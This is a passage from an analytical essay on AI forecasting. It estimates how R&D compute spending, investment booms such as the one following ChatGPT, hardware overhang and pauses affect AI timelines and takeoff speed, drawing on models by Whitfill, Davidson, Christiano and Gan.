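Whitfill and his coauthors acknowledge that two families are not much evidence, and some flattening remained after the adjustment. The test also covers only the first equation. Every model in a family has the same algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether more experimental compute leads to better algorithms. The assumption that it does accounts for the difference between ten months and two years in the example above, and it has much less support.

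### Delays under OpenAI's spending plan

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and his coauthors estimated OpenAI's past and future R&D compute. They estimated past spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted the dollars into FLOP, partly guessing which chips OpenAI had used. For future compute, they used OpenAI's own projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth would then continue at the rate planned for the final year. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

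If compute had stayed on trend, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029. Under OpenAI's plan, it would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years instead of four, because models reach any given horizon later at 80% reliability than at 50%. More of the progress therefore has to happen after growth has halved, when what would have been a year of progress takes two years.

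We can also read these delays as timeline costs. In the model, a developer that spent enough to stay on the old trend would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks four years sooner. A doubling gains only a few months, but staying on the trend would take far more compute, because the developer would have to raise its spending relative to the plan every year.

OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, which shortens the delay by an amount that depends on when the extra money arrives. Doubling the planned spending in every year would leave its growth rate unchanged and, in this model, bring milestones forward by one doubling time. To remove most of the four-year delay, OpenAI would need to sustain faster growth after 2028.

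The appendices relax two of the assumptions. One adds human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The other lets returns to compute fall as models get larger, as the remaining flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests they might. This fits the data better and increases the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

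Neither appendix includes AI systems in the research workforce. The main model omits researchers entirely, so it rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. If automated researchers could find better algorithms without much more compute, a spending slowdown would cause a shorter delay, and extra spending would save less time.

### Has compute growth sped up too?

Time horizons have recently grown much faster than the forecast assumed, which was a doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, down from 109 days with an earlier set of tasks. Part of that revision came from new estimates for old models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. But even the earlier estimate of 109 days is only about half the forecast's doubling time.

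The faster trend brings forward the date when AI reaches a one-month time horizon by about two and a half years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 200 times as long, or between seven and eight doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, AI reaches that horizon in the second half of 2029, in line with the trend date that Whitfill and his coauthors give. If each takes 89 days, AI reaches it around the beginning of 2027. OpenAI's projected slowdown doesn't start until about 2028, so it wouldn't delay the milestone on the faster trend.

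If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, R&D compute growth must have sped up by the same factor as horizon growth. Shortening the horizon's doubling time from seven months to 89 days means growing 2.4 times as fast in orders of magnitude, so a developer whose R&D compute had been growing 5× a year would have needed to reach nearly 50× a year. Public figures don't show anything close to that increase. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown at a steady 5× a year since 2020, and also notes a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

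Something other than compute may have sped up. The formula that gave 3.5× a year for algorithmic progress gives about 100× a year, well outside the original confidence interval, if we put in the 89-day doubling time and leave the slope at 0.45 and compute growth at 5×. Algorithms may have improved unusually fast, or the slope for Llama and Qwen may not apply to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

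*METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers spent little compute on this at first, so they could increase it much faster than their total budgets. That can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, and the post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. If so, the seven-month trend may again be a reasonable guide to later milestones, though AI would reach them sooner because of the progress already made.

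Some of the acceleration may also come from how METR measures time horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy range around when the trend sped up. This makes the faster trend less surprising and weakens the case for a constant ε, which depends on horizons having grown steadily.

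However, capability scores on the combined benchmark scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also sped up, growing 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the same method found an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that progress is fast and increasingly hard to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. According to Naam, the time horizon at 80% reliability on OpenAI's own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. Even the seven-month doubling time may therefore be too short for a milestone that involves automating actual research.

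The best evidence on a single company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

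METR's statement looks like a clear counterexample to proportionality, but it covers only training compute, while the model concerns all R&D compute, including experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. Once he allows for growth in R&D compute, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

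Under either explanation, doubling compute now saves Anthropic less time than it would have a year earlier. If the 1.9-fold acceleration is real and comes from AI assistance, effective compute gains orders of magnitude 1.9 times as fast, and the time saved under the hand rule falls from 3.3 months to about 1.8. If the acceleration comes entirely from faster growth in R&D compute, as proportionality requires, the time saved in Whitfill's model falls from 5.2 months to about 2.7.

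## How demonstrations, investment and rivals add to the acceleration

The hand rule counts only the compute that one developer buys. But a larger model may also impress people outside the company, leading investors to offer more money, researchers to move into the field, and rivals to hurry to catch up. These responses also make AGI arrive sooner. Their indirect effect could in principle be larger than the direct one, but it is much harder to estimate because every step depends on what other people would have done anyway.

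| Step | Quantity needed | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model leads to a striking demonstration | How much of the reaction is due to the extra compute | When another laboratory would have shown something similar |
| The demonstration attracts money | Extra investment in each year | What investors would have spent anyway |
| It attracts researchers | Extra people working on the strongest models | How many would have joined later |
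| Rivals speed up | Extra compute that rivals buy | What they had already planned to buy |
| AGI arrives sooner | Share of the extra money that pays for frontier research | How fast effective compute would have grown anyway |

The first counterfactual matters most. If ChatGPT set off an investment boom that GPT-4 would otherwise have set off, the boom began about fifteen weeks early, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. AGI would come forward by less than that, because better chips and algorithms would still arrive on the same dates as before. In the earlier breakdown, spending growth accounts for 0.56 of the 1.18 OOM that effective compute gains each year, so moving all spending forward by fifteen weeks brings AGI forward by about seven weeks. A demonstration can bring AGI forward by more than this only if it makes spending grow faster afterwards,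 or if the extra compute also leads to better algorithms.

### The exchange about ChatGPT

The most explicit estimate of the whole chain is in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an early 2023 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that get high ratings. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, and some people in AI safety thought the technique had sped up dangerous progress. Christiano disagreed, and guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

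A critic replied that ChatGPT alone had been worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The critic credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano found the figure unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT took off because the public had badly underestimated language models, and that people would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He suggested asking instead how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long.

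The critic then explained where the $10 billion came from. Total AI investment in 2023, including large companies' internal spending, might be $200–500 billion. It might vary by about 50% from year to year, and perhaps half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on how well AI products did. ChatGPT needed to account for only 8% to 20% of this half to be worth $10 billion.

Christiano had also objected that if effects were this large, then GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and everything else that mattered would together account for far more than the total variation in investment. He later withdrew part of this objection, because independent causes add up by variance rather than by effect size. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion.

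Much of the disagreement was about the size of total investment. Once Christiano saw that the critic meant $10 billion out of $200–500 billion, he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2–5%. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the release as a whole brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

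The critic still expected something closer to 8–16 weeks, partly because much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as important as an average dollar of AI investment. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between developers much worse.

### Checking the conversion

The hand rule gives roughly the same answer as Christiano if effective compute grows slowly. At 2.5× a year, a lasting rise of 2–5% brings AGI forward by about one to three weeks. At 12× a year, the same rise brings it forward by only 0.4 to 1 week.

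| Lasting rise in investment | Weeks gained at 2.5× a year | Weeks gained at 12× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 6% (2% with a multiplier of 3) | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 25% (5% with a multiplier of 5) | 12.7 | 4.7 |

These figures assume that 2% more investment means 2% more compute for the leading developers. That is doubtful, because the total includes every AI startup and most of the money goes elsewhere. The figures also leave out the effect of compute on algorithms. If algorithms improve in proportion to compute, as in the model by Whitfill and his coauthors, and compute grows 5× a year, the 2–5% rise gains 0.6 to 1.6 weeks. This is fairly close to Christiano's guess, and it doesn't require assuming that effective compute grows slowly.

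His figure for a temporary increase looks generous. If spending on chips grows 3.5× a year and developers spend an extra 5% in the first year only, then by the second year the extra chips make up about 1% of all the chips they have bought. That is equivalent to less than two days of growth at 12× a year.

The critic's multiplier seems reasonable given another of the critic's guesses, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. If a tenth of all AI investment already went to AGI research, a new dollar would count for 2.9 times as much as an average one if half of the new money went there, and 5.3 times as much if all of it did. Even with the multiplier, the gain is under five weeks when background growth is 12× a year. Reaching 8–16 weeks requires either much slower background growth or a substantial contribution from the race. A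 5% chance that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by two years would add about five weeks to the expected effect, so the estimate depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

Another commenter doubted the total and guessed that the major companies would together spend more like $50 billion on AI in 2023. In that case $10 billion would be a 20% increase, equal to nearly four weeks of growth at 12× a year. Critics who think the total is inflated should therefore expect a larger acceleration from the same $10 billion.

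In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture makes a different objection to Christiano's essay. It argues that progress is roughly exponential at first, so even a small early push has large consequences later. It also points out that researchers who each excuse their own contribution as minor can together cause a large acceleration. The second point seems right to me, in that weeks of acceleration add up, but the first needs a qualification. If someone moves an exponential curve one week earlier, the gap in capability grows over time, but every milestone still arrives exactly one week early.

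The time gained grows only if the push raises the growth rate. A single lasting 12% increase in spending brings AGI forward by two to three weeks when growth is 12× a year. If spending instead rises by an additional 12% every year, a milestone that was four years away arrives about nine weeks early. A race between developers might well raise the growth rate in this way, so the critic's concern about rivals matters more than the $10 billion.

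### Would someone else have released it?

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI offered similar models to software developers, and few people paid attention. Christiano thought the main differences were that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant and that anyone could easily use it. If so, earlier spending on compute made the demonstration possible, but its date depended on a product decision. Crediting a larger training run with the entire public reaction to such a product would overstate its effect.

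Google had also trained a conversational model, LaMDA, by early 2022, which suggests a rival could have produced something similar within months if it had wanted to. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence against this. It came out soon after ChatGPT and behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Microsoft appeared to have trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it poorly and could have done much better with the same methods. If the critic was right, OpenAI's lead in making a usable chatbot may have lasted longer than fifteen weeks.

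Conjecture's example of a slow discovery is prompting a model to reason step by step before it answers. A small circle of users knew about this technique for a few years before it became common knowledge, and developers then started training models to reason this way. Researchers therefore can't assume that an idea they find obvious will occur to everyone else at once.

More recently, the leading laboratories have caught up with each other quickly. AI to ROI's *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*, a summary of the annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that American and Chinese models have swapped first place several times since early 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American one in February 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percentage points. When the leaders are this close, withholding one demonstration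 probably delays the public reaction by only a few months. Everyone also has more reason to worry about falling behind, so any reaction may be stronger.

### What investors actually spent

Any large, immediate increase in total investment caused by ChatGPT is hard to see in the annual figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds up acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding and public offerings involving AI companies. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* covers capital spending by the largest cloud companies, much of it unrelated to AI. The two measure different things and partly overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

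| Year | Corporate investment in AI ($ billion) | Capital spending by large cloud companies ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 361 | 131 |
| 2022 | 253 | 159 |
| 2023 | 201 | 154 |
| 2024 | 253 | 241 |
| 2025 | 582 | 416 |

Both totals fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT could still have had a large effect, because investment might have fallen further without it. Carta's *It's been a tough year to raise VC* reports that AI startups on its platform raised $754 million in Series A rounds, an early stage of venture funding, in the first quarter of 2023. This was 58% more than in the previous quarter, while most of the venture market was shrinking.

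The extra $280 million or so would come to about $1.1 billion over a year, far less than $10 billion. But Carta's figure leaves out companies that don't use its platform, as well as any staff and chips that Google moved to language models. The critic expected much of the $10 billion to come from this kind of internal shift, which no public total includes.

Spending clearly rose sharply later. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* uses company filings to put growth at about 70% a year. Measuring from GPT-4's release is reasonable, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 caused the growth. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive dates much the same boom to ChatGPT's launch, also based on timing. The two releases were too close together to separate their effects using annual spending figures.

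*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft began to invest on a different scale in 2023, and interprets this as the start of an infrastructure race. Vanguard's investment total was flat that year. Both could be true if the companies bought more AI chips but cut other projects, because a total that includes warehouses and offices can hide a shift towards data centres.

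The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* comes closer to estimating the extra spending because it states a baseline. It compares the American economy in the second quarter of 2025 with how large it would have been if investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment had stayed on its trend from 2011 to late 2022. Official figures imply that the economy was 0.2–0.3% larger. The author thinks those figures miss some of the spending by the five biggest investors, and puts the full difference at about 0.6%, which is about $180 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

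But that is the whole AI boom, and ChatGPT's share of it depends on when the boom would have begun without it. If GPT-4 would have started it fifteen weeks later, and spending grew 70% a year in either case, ChatGPT raised spending on any given date by about 17%. This is well above the 2–5% that Christiano accepted, but at 12× a year it brings AGI forward by only about three weeks, which is within his range for the release as a whole. If the boom would instead have started a year later, ChatGPT brings AGI forward by about eleven weeks. A lasting effect of several weeks looks plausible given the later figures, but we can't tell from them which of these assumptions is correct.

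### Studies that use the release date

Economists have tried to measure ChatGPT's effect more reliably by comparing groups it should have affected differently. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares American startups by how exposed their work was to automation by generative AI. After ChatGPT's release, venture investors moved towards smaller and more frequent investments, and more companies formed. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, the number of active startups rose by about 7% in the more exposed sectors.

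This is useful evidence that ChatGPT affected where venture capital went, but it provides little evidence about the amount of frontier research. Many of the new companies presumably use AI models without training them. A comparison between sectors also cannot detect an increase in funding that affected all of them equally.

Public enthusiasm may not lead to investment. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) examines Chinese companies after ChatGPT's release, comparing them with others in the same industries. An index of AI-related rhetoric rises by 0.385 relative to the comparison group, while a measure of substantive investment falls by 0.215. An estimate based on announcements could therefore get the direction of the change in investment wrong for some companies.

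The figures for researchers are weaker still. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) examines an index that compares growth in hiring of people with AI skills to growth in all hiring. The index's median across 27 European countries was below zero from 2021 to 2023 and rose to 6.8 in 2024. Part of the rise was a return to earlier levels, and the index can go up just because companies hire fewer people for other jobs.

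Bertamini and his coauthors also found that more venture capital in one year was associated with a higher index the next, as one would expect if money attracts talent. The result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when they stopped adjusting for differences between countries and years. When they treated ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the start of a change in hiring and employment, three of their four comparisons failed a basic check because the groups had already been moving apart. The same problem could easily affect studies of investment, as AI was improving and attracting money before ChatGPT.

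### How rivals and governments responded

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes capital spending by cloud companies as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose customers and AI developer partnerships to rivals. A demonstration can therefore raise spending even at companies that doubt the spending will pay off. But this response isn't automatic, since Apple saw the same products and made no comparable increase in investment.

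New developers also entered the field. In early 2023, Elon Musk reportedly approached AI researchers about starting a laboratory to compete with OpenAI. The critic in the exchange worried more about new developers than about the direct effect on timelines, since each one makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. An estimate of the extra investment alone would leave out this effect.

In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. Six days later, DeepSeek's app reached first place among free downloads in Apple's American app store, and in March China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. These events may not have been a chain of responses, since Stargate came before DeepSeek's success and a fund of that size presumably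 took more than a few weeks to plan.

China was also funding AI long before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The Chinese government would certainly have spent some money on AI after 2022 even without ChatGPT.

European governments have spent much less. Stanford HAI counts about $454 million in British public commitments to AI in 2024, or 28% of the country's total for the previous decade or so, and about $207 million in Germany, or 40% of its total. These are large increases for both governments, but companies spend hundreds of billions, so the increases would barely change the date of AGI even if a demonstration had caused all of them.

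DeepSeek's success suggested that developers could build strong models more cheaply, which could have reduced spending. Dolan writes in *AI and gravity-defying US GDP* that there was a brief crisis of confidence among investors, but that it did not seem to slow the construction of data centres. Developers who learn to do more with each chip may reasonably want more chips, so a demonstration of efficiency can also intensify a race.

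### Demonstrations that slow developers down

The same public attention can also lead to restraint. In 2026, demonstrations and incidents prompted calls to slow down, and developers paused some of their work. An estimate that includes the investment a striking model attracts should also include these delays, because they may be larger than the acceleration from that investment.

In a discussion of how people would respond to evidence of danger, Christiano guessed that concern would delay AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle. For the middle of the range of scenarios where things go badly, he guessed one to two years. Even three months is several times his estimate of how much ChatGPT's release sped up AI development.

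A demonstration therefore doesn't need to make restraint very likely to offset the speedup from the investment it attracts. If it raises the probability of a six-month delay by ten percentage points, the expected delay is about 2.6 weeks, roughly the middle of Christiano's one to four weeks for ChatGPT. If it raises the probability by only two points, the expected delay is half a week, and the demonstration still speeds up AI on balance. Nobody has measured this probability, and people's guesses probably depend on how much they trust companies and governments.

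As with investment, the effect of an incident depends on what would have happened without it. If another laboratory would soon have caused a similar incident, the first one only brings the restraint forward. Restraint also helps more when AI is close to being dangerous. Christiano made a version of this point about ChatGPT, arguing that an earlier public awakening did little harm because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risks. A week of delay just before AGI could be worth far more.

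A pause usually delays AGI by less than its length, because developers recover some of the missed progress afterwards. If only one developer stops and a rival was equally close to AGI, the date may hardly change. Pausing a single kind of training may delay AGI even less, because researchers can use the idle chips for other experiments.

More attention from politicians doesn't guarantee restraint either. Stanford HAI's count of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, but industry's share nearly tripled to 37%, making industry the largest group. The critic who commented on Christiano's essay expected regulation to be harder to pass with Microsoft and Google both racing to build AI. Another commenter pointed out that large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A government that sees a striking demonstration may also decide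 it needs to build the technology first.

Christiano also defended early demonstrations with a version of the overhang argument, that if people underestimate AI for longer, they will invest less at first and then raise spending more abruptly. He would much rather transformative AI arrived when the largest training runs cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion. Conjecture replied that getting more out of existing models itself speeds up progress, and that nobody knows which capabilities are safe to bring forward.

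## How much of the hardware overhang early scaling removes

Christiano's argument, like Altman's, depends on how much unused hardware would be available for a sudden jump later. Spending more now uses up some of that hardware. But the world keeps making chips, so early scaling does not reduce the overhang one-for-one with the compute developers buy.

We can measure the hardware overhang in OOM:

hardware overhang = log₁₀ (compute that developers could move to AI development within a stated time ÷ compute they use for it now)

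People can get very different answers from the same facts, depending on what they count as AI development.

| Compute in use now | Compute available for the same purpose | Overhang (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| One training run on 5% of a company's chips | All the company's chips | 1.3 |
| All research, on 50% of a company's chips | All the company's chips | 0.3 |
| One training run on 1% of the world's AI chips | 10–40% of the world's AI chips | 1.0–1.6 |
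| One training run on 5% of the world's AI chips | 10–40% of the world's AI chips | 0.3–0.9 |

OpenAI probably came close to both company figures in 2025, so it could have made its final training run about 20 times larger but could only have doubled its research compute. The 20-fold increase matters more to someone worried about one giant model, while the doubling matters more to someone worried about AI systems running vast numbers of experiments.

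The figures for the world rest on the rough estimates given earlier. The time allowed also matters. Within a few months, developers can only move existing chips. Within a year, they can also use new ones, which could add another 0.5 OOM if the world's stock keeps tripling annually.

### Using a larger share of the world's chips

Very fast takeoffs probably depend on this reserve of chips. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives about a 25% chance that, if AGI arrives by 2100, the takeoff from 20% to 100% automation lasts less than a year. He thinks much of the speed in those cases comes from developers using a larger fraction of the world's chips. He estimates that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, which would give developers an excellent reason to move chips into training. Making more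 chips or adding researchers is slower, because the complex supply chain for AI chips makes production hard to scale up, and new researchers may take years to become useful, especially in hardware.

How far the reserve could carry a takeoff depends on the FLOP gap. Davidson's best guess is that the gap is 4 OOM. If the largest run grows from 1% of the world's chips to 40%, it covers 1.6 OOM, and developers still need a 250-fold improvement from other sources. Davidson also takes seriously a much smaller gap of about 1 OOM. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and making a model three times as big, with training data to match, takes about ten times as much compute. If a tenfold increase is enough to get from 20% automation to 100%, a developer could cross the gap by going from 1% of the world's chips to 10%, without new chips or better algorithms.

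A developer that already used 20% of the world's chips when takeoff began could at most double its share, which would add only 0.3 orders of magnitude of compute. Early scaling therefore reduces the overhang if it raises the developer's share. Davidson notes that much recent AI progress came from raising this share, and that this can't continue forever.

At current rates, however, the share rises by only about a fifth each year, because ordinary scaling mostly keeps up with the growth of the reserve. At that pace, the share would take nearly 13 years to go from 1% to 10%.

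Davidson has criticised a simpler takeoff model for treating this reserve as fixed. He thinks the reserve doubles every couple of years because global spending on AI chips keeps growing. He therefore thinks the model underestimates the benefit of raising spending quickly. If takeoff starts sooner, the reserve has had less time to grow.

In the earlier example, where compute grows 4× a year and algorithms improve 3×, a developer that permanently doubles its compute starts takeoff 3.3 months earlier. If the world's stock of chips triples every year, the stock at the start of takeoff is 0.13 OOM smaller than it would have been. The largest run at that point is also about 0.13 OOM bigger, because the developer has had 3.3 months less algorithmic progress and has to make up for it with more chips. The hardware overhang at the start of takeoff therefore falls by roughly a quarter of an OOM.

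Only half of that reduction is a clear gain, because the other half comes from using chips in place of better algorithms, which can still be found during takeoff. Even if we count both halves, removing an order of magnitude of hardware overhang would take about 14 times as much compute and bring the start of takeoff forward by just over a year.

A takeoff might also be fast even without unused hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but still quick by evolutionary standards. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power to run might be clever enough to discover new algorithms that get more out of the same chips.

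### Gan's equations

So far we have only counted chips. To estimate how much additional chips would speed up takeoff, we also need to know how compute affects the speed of research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a November 2026 working paper by the economist Li Gan, gives a simple model of this relationship. The paper is mainly about limiting the risk of catastrophe, but its equations for compute and capability work without that part.

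Compute K doubles every six months:

K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6)

Here t is the number of months since takeoff began. The speed of progress depends on the compute used for capability research and on how good the current AI is at helping:

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(x × K)

F measures capability on a scale from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The takeoff from 0 to 1 begins and ends later than Davidson's. The share of the lab's compute that goes to capability research is x, normally one half. Better models are better at AI research, so the function φ(F) makes research with the same compute ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the beginning.

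The speed of research grows with the square root of research compute, so a lab with four times the compute makes progress only twice as fast. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months. Compute grows 8-fold in that time, which makes research 2.8 times as fast, and AI assistance multiplies that by ten, so progress is 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

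Now suppose the lab waits a year before starting. Its compute quadruples, so one eighth of the new total equals one half of the old. By using one eighth of its compute for research instead of one half, the lab can follow the original path exactly, with every milestone a year late. Gan calls this the "replay identity". It holds through takeoff because compute keeps growing at the same rate.

So accumulated chips speed up takeoff only if the lab uses them for capability research. A lab that restarts with one eighth of its compute on capability research takes off no faster than one that never waited, and has another three eighths to spend on customers or safety research. In the model, a rule limiting capability research to that share after a halt would completely stop the hardware overhang from speeding up takeoff. The rule would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to know what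 the chips were being used for, and Gan acknowledges that safety research is difficult to tell apart from capability research.

### A 12-month halt at the start of takeoff

Suppose a lab stops all capability research for 12 months at the very start of takeoff and then goes back to using one half, as it probably would under pressure from rivals.

The lab has to do as much research as before, since φ depends only on capability. But it has more chips to do it with. Let r be the speed of research when the lab restarts, compared with its speed at the same capability before the halt. The rest of takeoff then lasts T months, where:

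r × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1 ≈ 1.83

The right-hand side is the research done in a normal 18-month takeoff. The exponents contain 12 rather than 6 because when compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every twelve.

If chips keep accumulating as usual, the lab restarts with four times as much compute, so r is 2. Solving the equation gives a T of about 11.2 months. Takeoff ends 23.2 months after it began, only 5.2 months later than it would without the halt. Gan reports the same delay. When takeoff ends, the square root of compute has grown 3.83-fold instead of 2.83-fold, so progress is 35% faster.

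These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the halt doesn't affect the chip supply. If compute only doubles during the 12 months, r is about 1.41, and if it doesn't grow at all, r is 1. In every case, chip growth returns to normal when research restarts.

| | No halt | Halt, chips accumulate as usual | Halt, chip growth halves | Halt, chip growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute after the halt, relative to the start | – | 4 | 2 | 1 |
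| Takeoff, not counting the halt (months) | 18 | 11.2 | 14.4 | 18 |
| Second half of the capability scale (months) | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Delay in reaching the end (months) | 0 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 12 |
| Final speed, relative to no halt | 1 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1 |

If chips accumulate regardless, a lab that keeps scaling has a timeline cost of 5.2 months compared with one that halts, and the smoothing benefit is a takeoff 6.8 months longer with a final speed 26% lower. If chip growth would have stopped during the halt, the timeline cost is a full year and the smoothing benefit is zero. The share of missed progress that the halted lab recovers, called c in the earlier example of a two-year restraint, is 56% if chips accumulate regardless, 30% if chip growth halves, and zero if it stops. The lab recovers this progress over the whole of takeoff rather than all at once.

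Whether the halt shortens takeoff depends on when we start counting. From the first milestone to the last, takeoff lasts 23.2 months with the halt and 18 without it. The halt gives people a year to study the first model. After that, the first half of the capability scale takes 9.1 months instead of 15.1, but the second half, which is presumably more dangerous, is only about three and a half weeks shorter. I think many people would happily accept that exchange if they could do anything useful with the year.

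The longer the halt, the faster the takeoff that follows. After a two-year halt with chips accumulating as usual, takeoff would last 6.5 months and end 12.5 months late. After a five-year halt, compute would have grown about a thousandfold and takeoff would last one month. Gan mentions a similar warning from the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, that compute left unused under an international agreement could make takeoff very fast once the agreement ends.

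A related problem can arise before any agreement ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that have both paused, with one six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly restarts when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which is still paused. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years only 5.74, because it has more chips the longer it waits. The capability gap is the same in each case, but inspectors have much less time to detect a later restart.

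The delays in the table show that overhang makes a pause less helpful than it appears, but they don't show that a pause does harm overall. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that people often fail to say which of these two claims they are making. A 12-month halt that delays the end by 5.2 months clearly helps less than it appears to. To show that it does harm, one would also have to show that the faster takeoff caused by the overhang is bad enough to outweigh both the delay and the year of preparation.

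### How far to trust the numbers

The inputs are illustrative. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has tested the square-root assumption at this stage of AI development. The tenfold gain from AI assistance does not affect the result as long as takeoff still lasts 18 months at full speed, because the halted lab gets the same help at each level of capability.

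The length of takeoff matters more. Gan also considers a takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed. A 12-month halt at the start, with chips accumulating as usual, shortens this takeoff by ten months, so it ends only two months later. But the final speed rises by just 12.5%, because a year's worth of extra chips makes less difference after three years of growth.

A slowdown today would also be quite different from a halt at the start of takeoff. Suppose Gan's equations also held before takeoff, and a lab stopped for 12 months beginning three years before takeoff. Research capacity would then be only an eighth of its level at the start of takeoff, so the lab would miss fairly little research and make it up quickly afterwards. Takeoff would start two months late and end about three weeks late, which would shorten its 18-month length by about 1.3 months.

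Both effects are small in this case. Continuing to scale makes takeoff end three weeks earlier and last 1.3 months longer. This seemingly good trade depends on the world buying just as many AI chips during a year in which the leading lab does no capability research, which seems hard to believe at the moment.

### AI pays for its own chips

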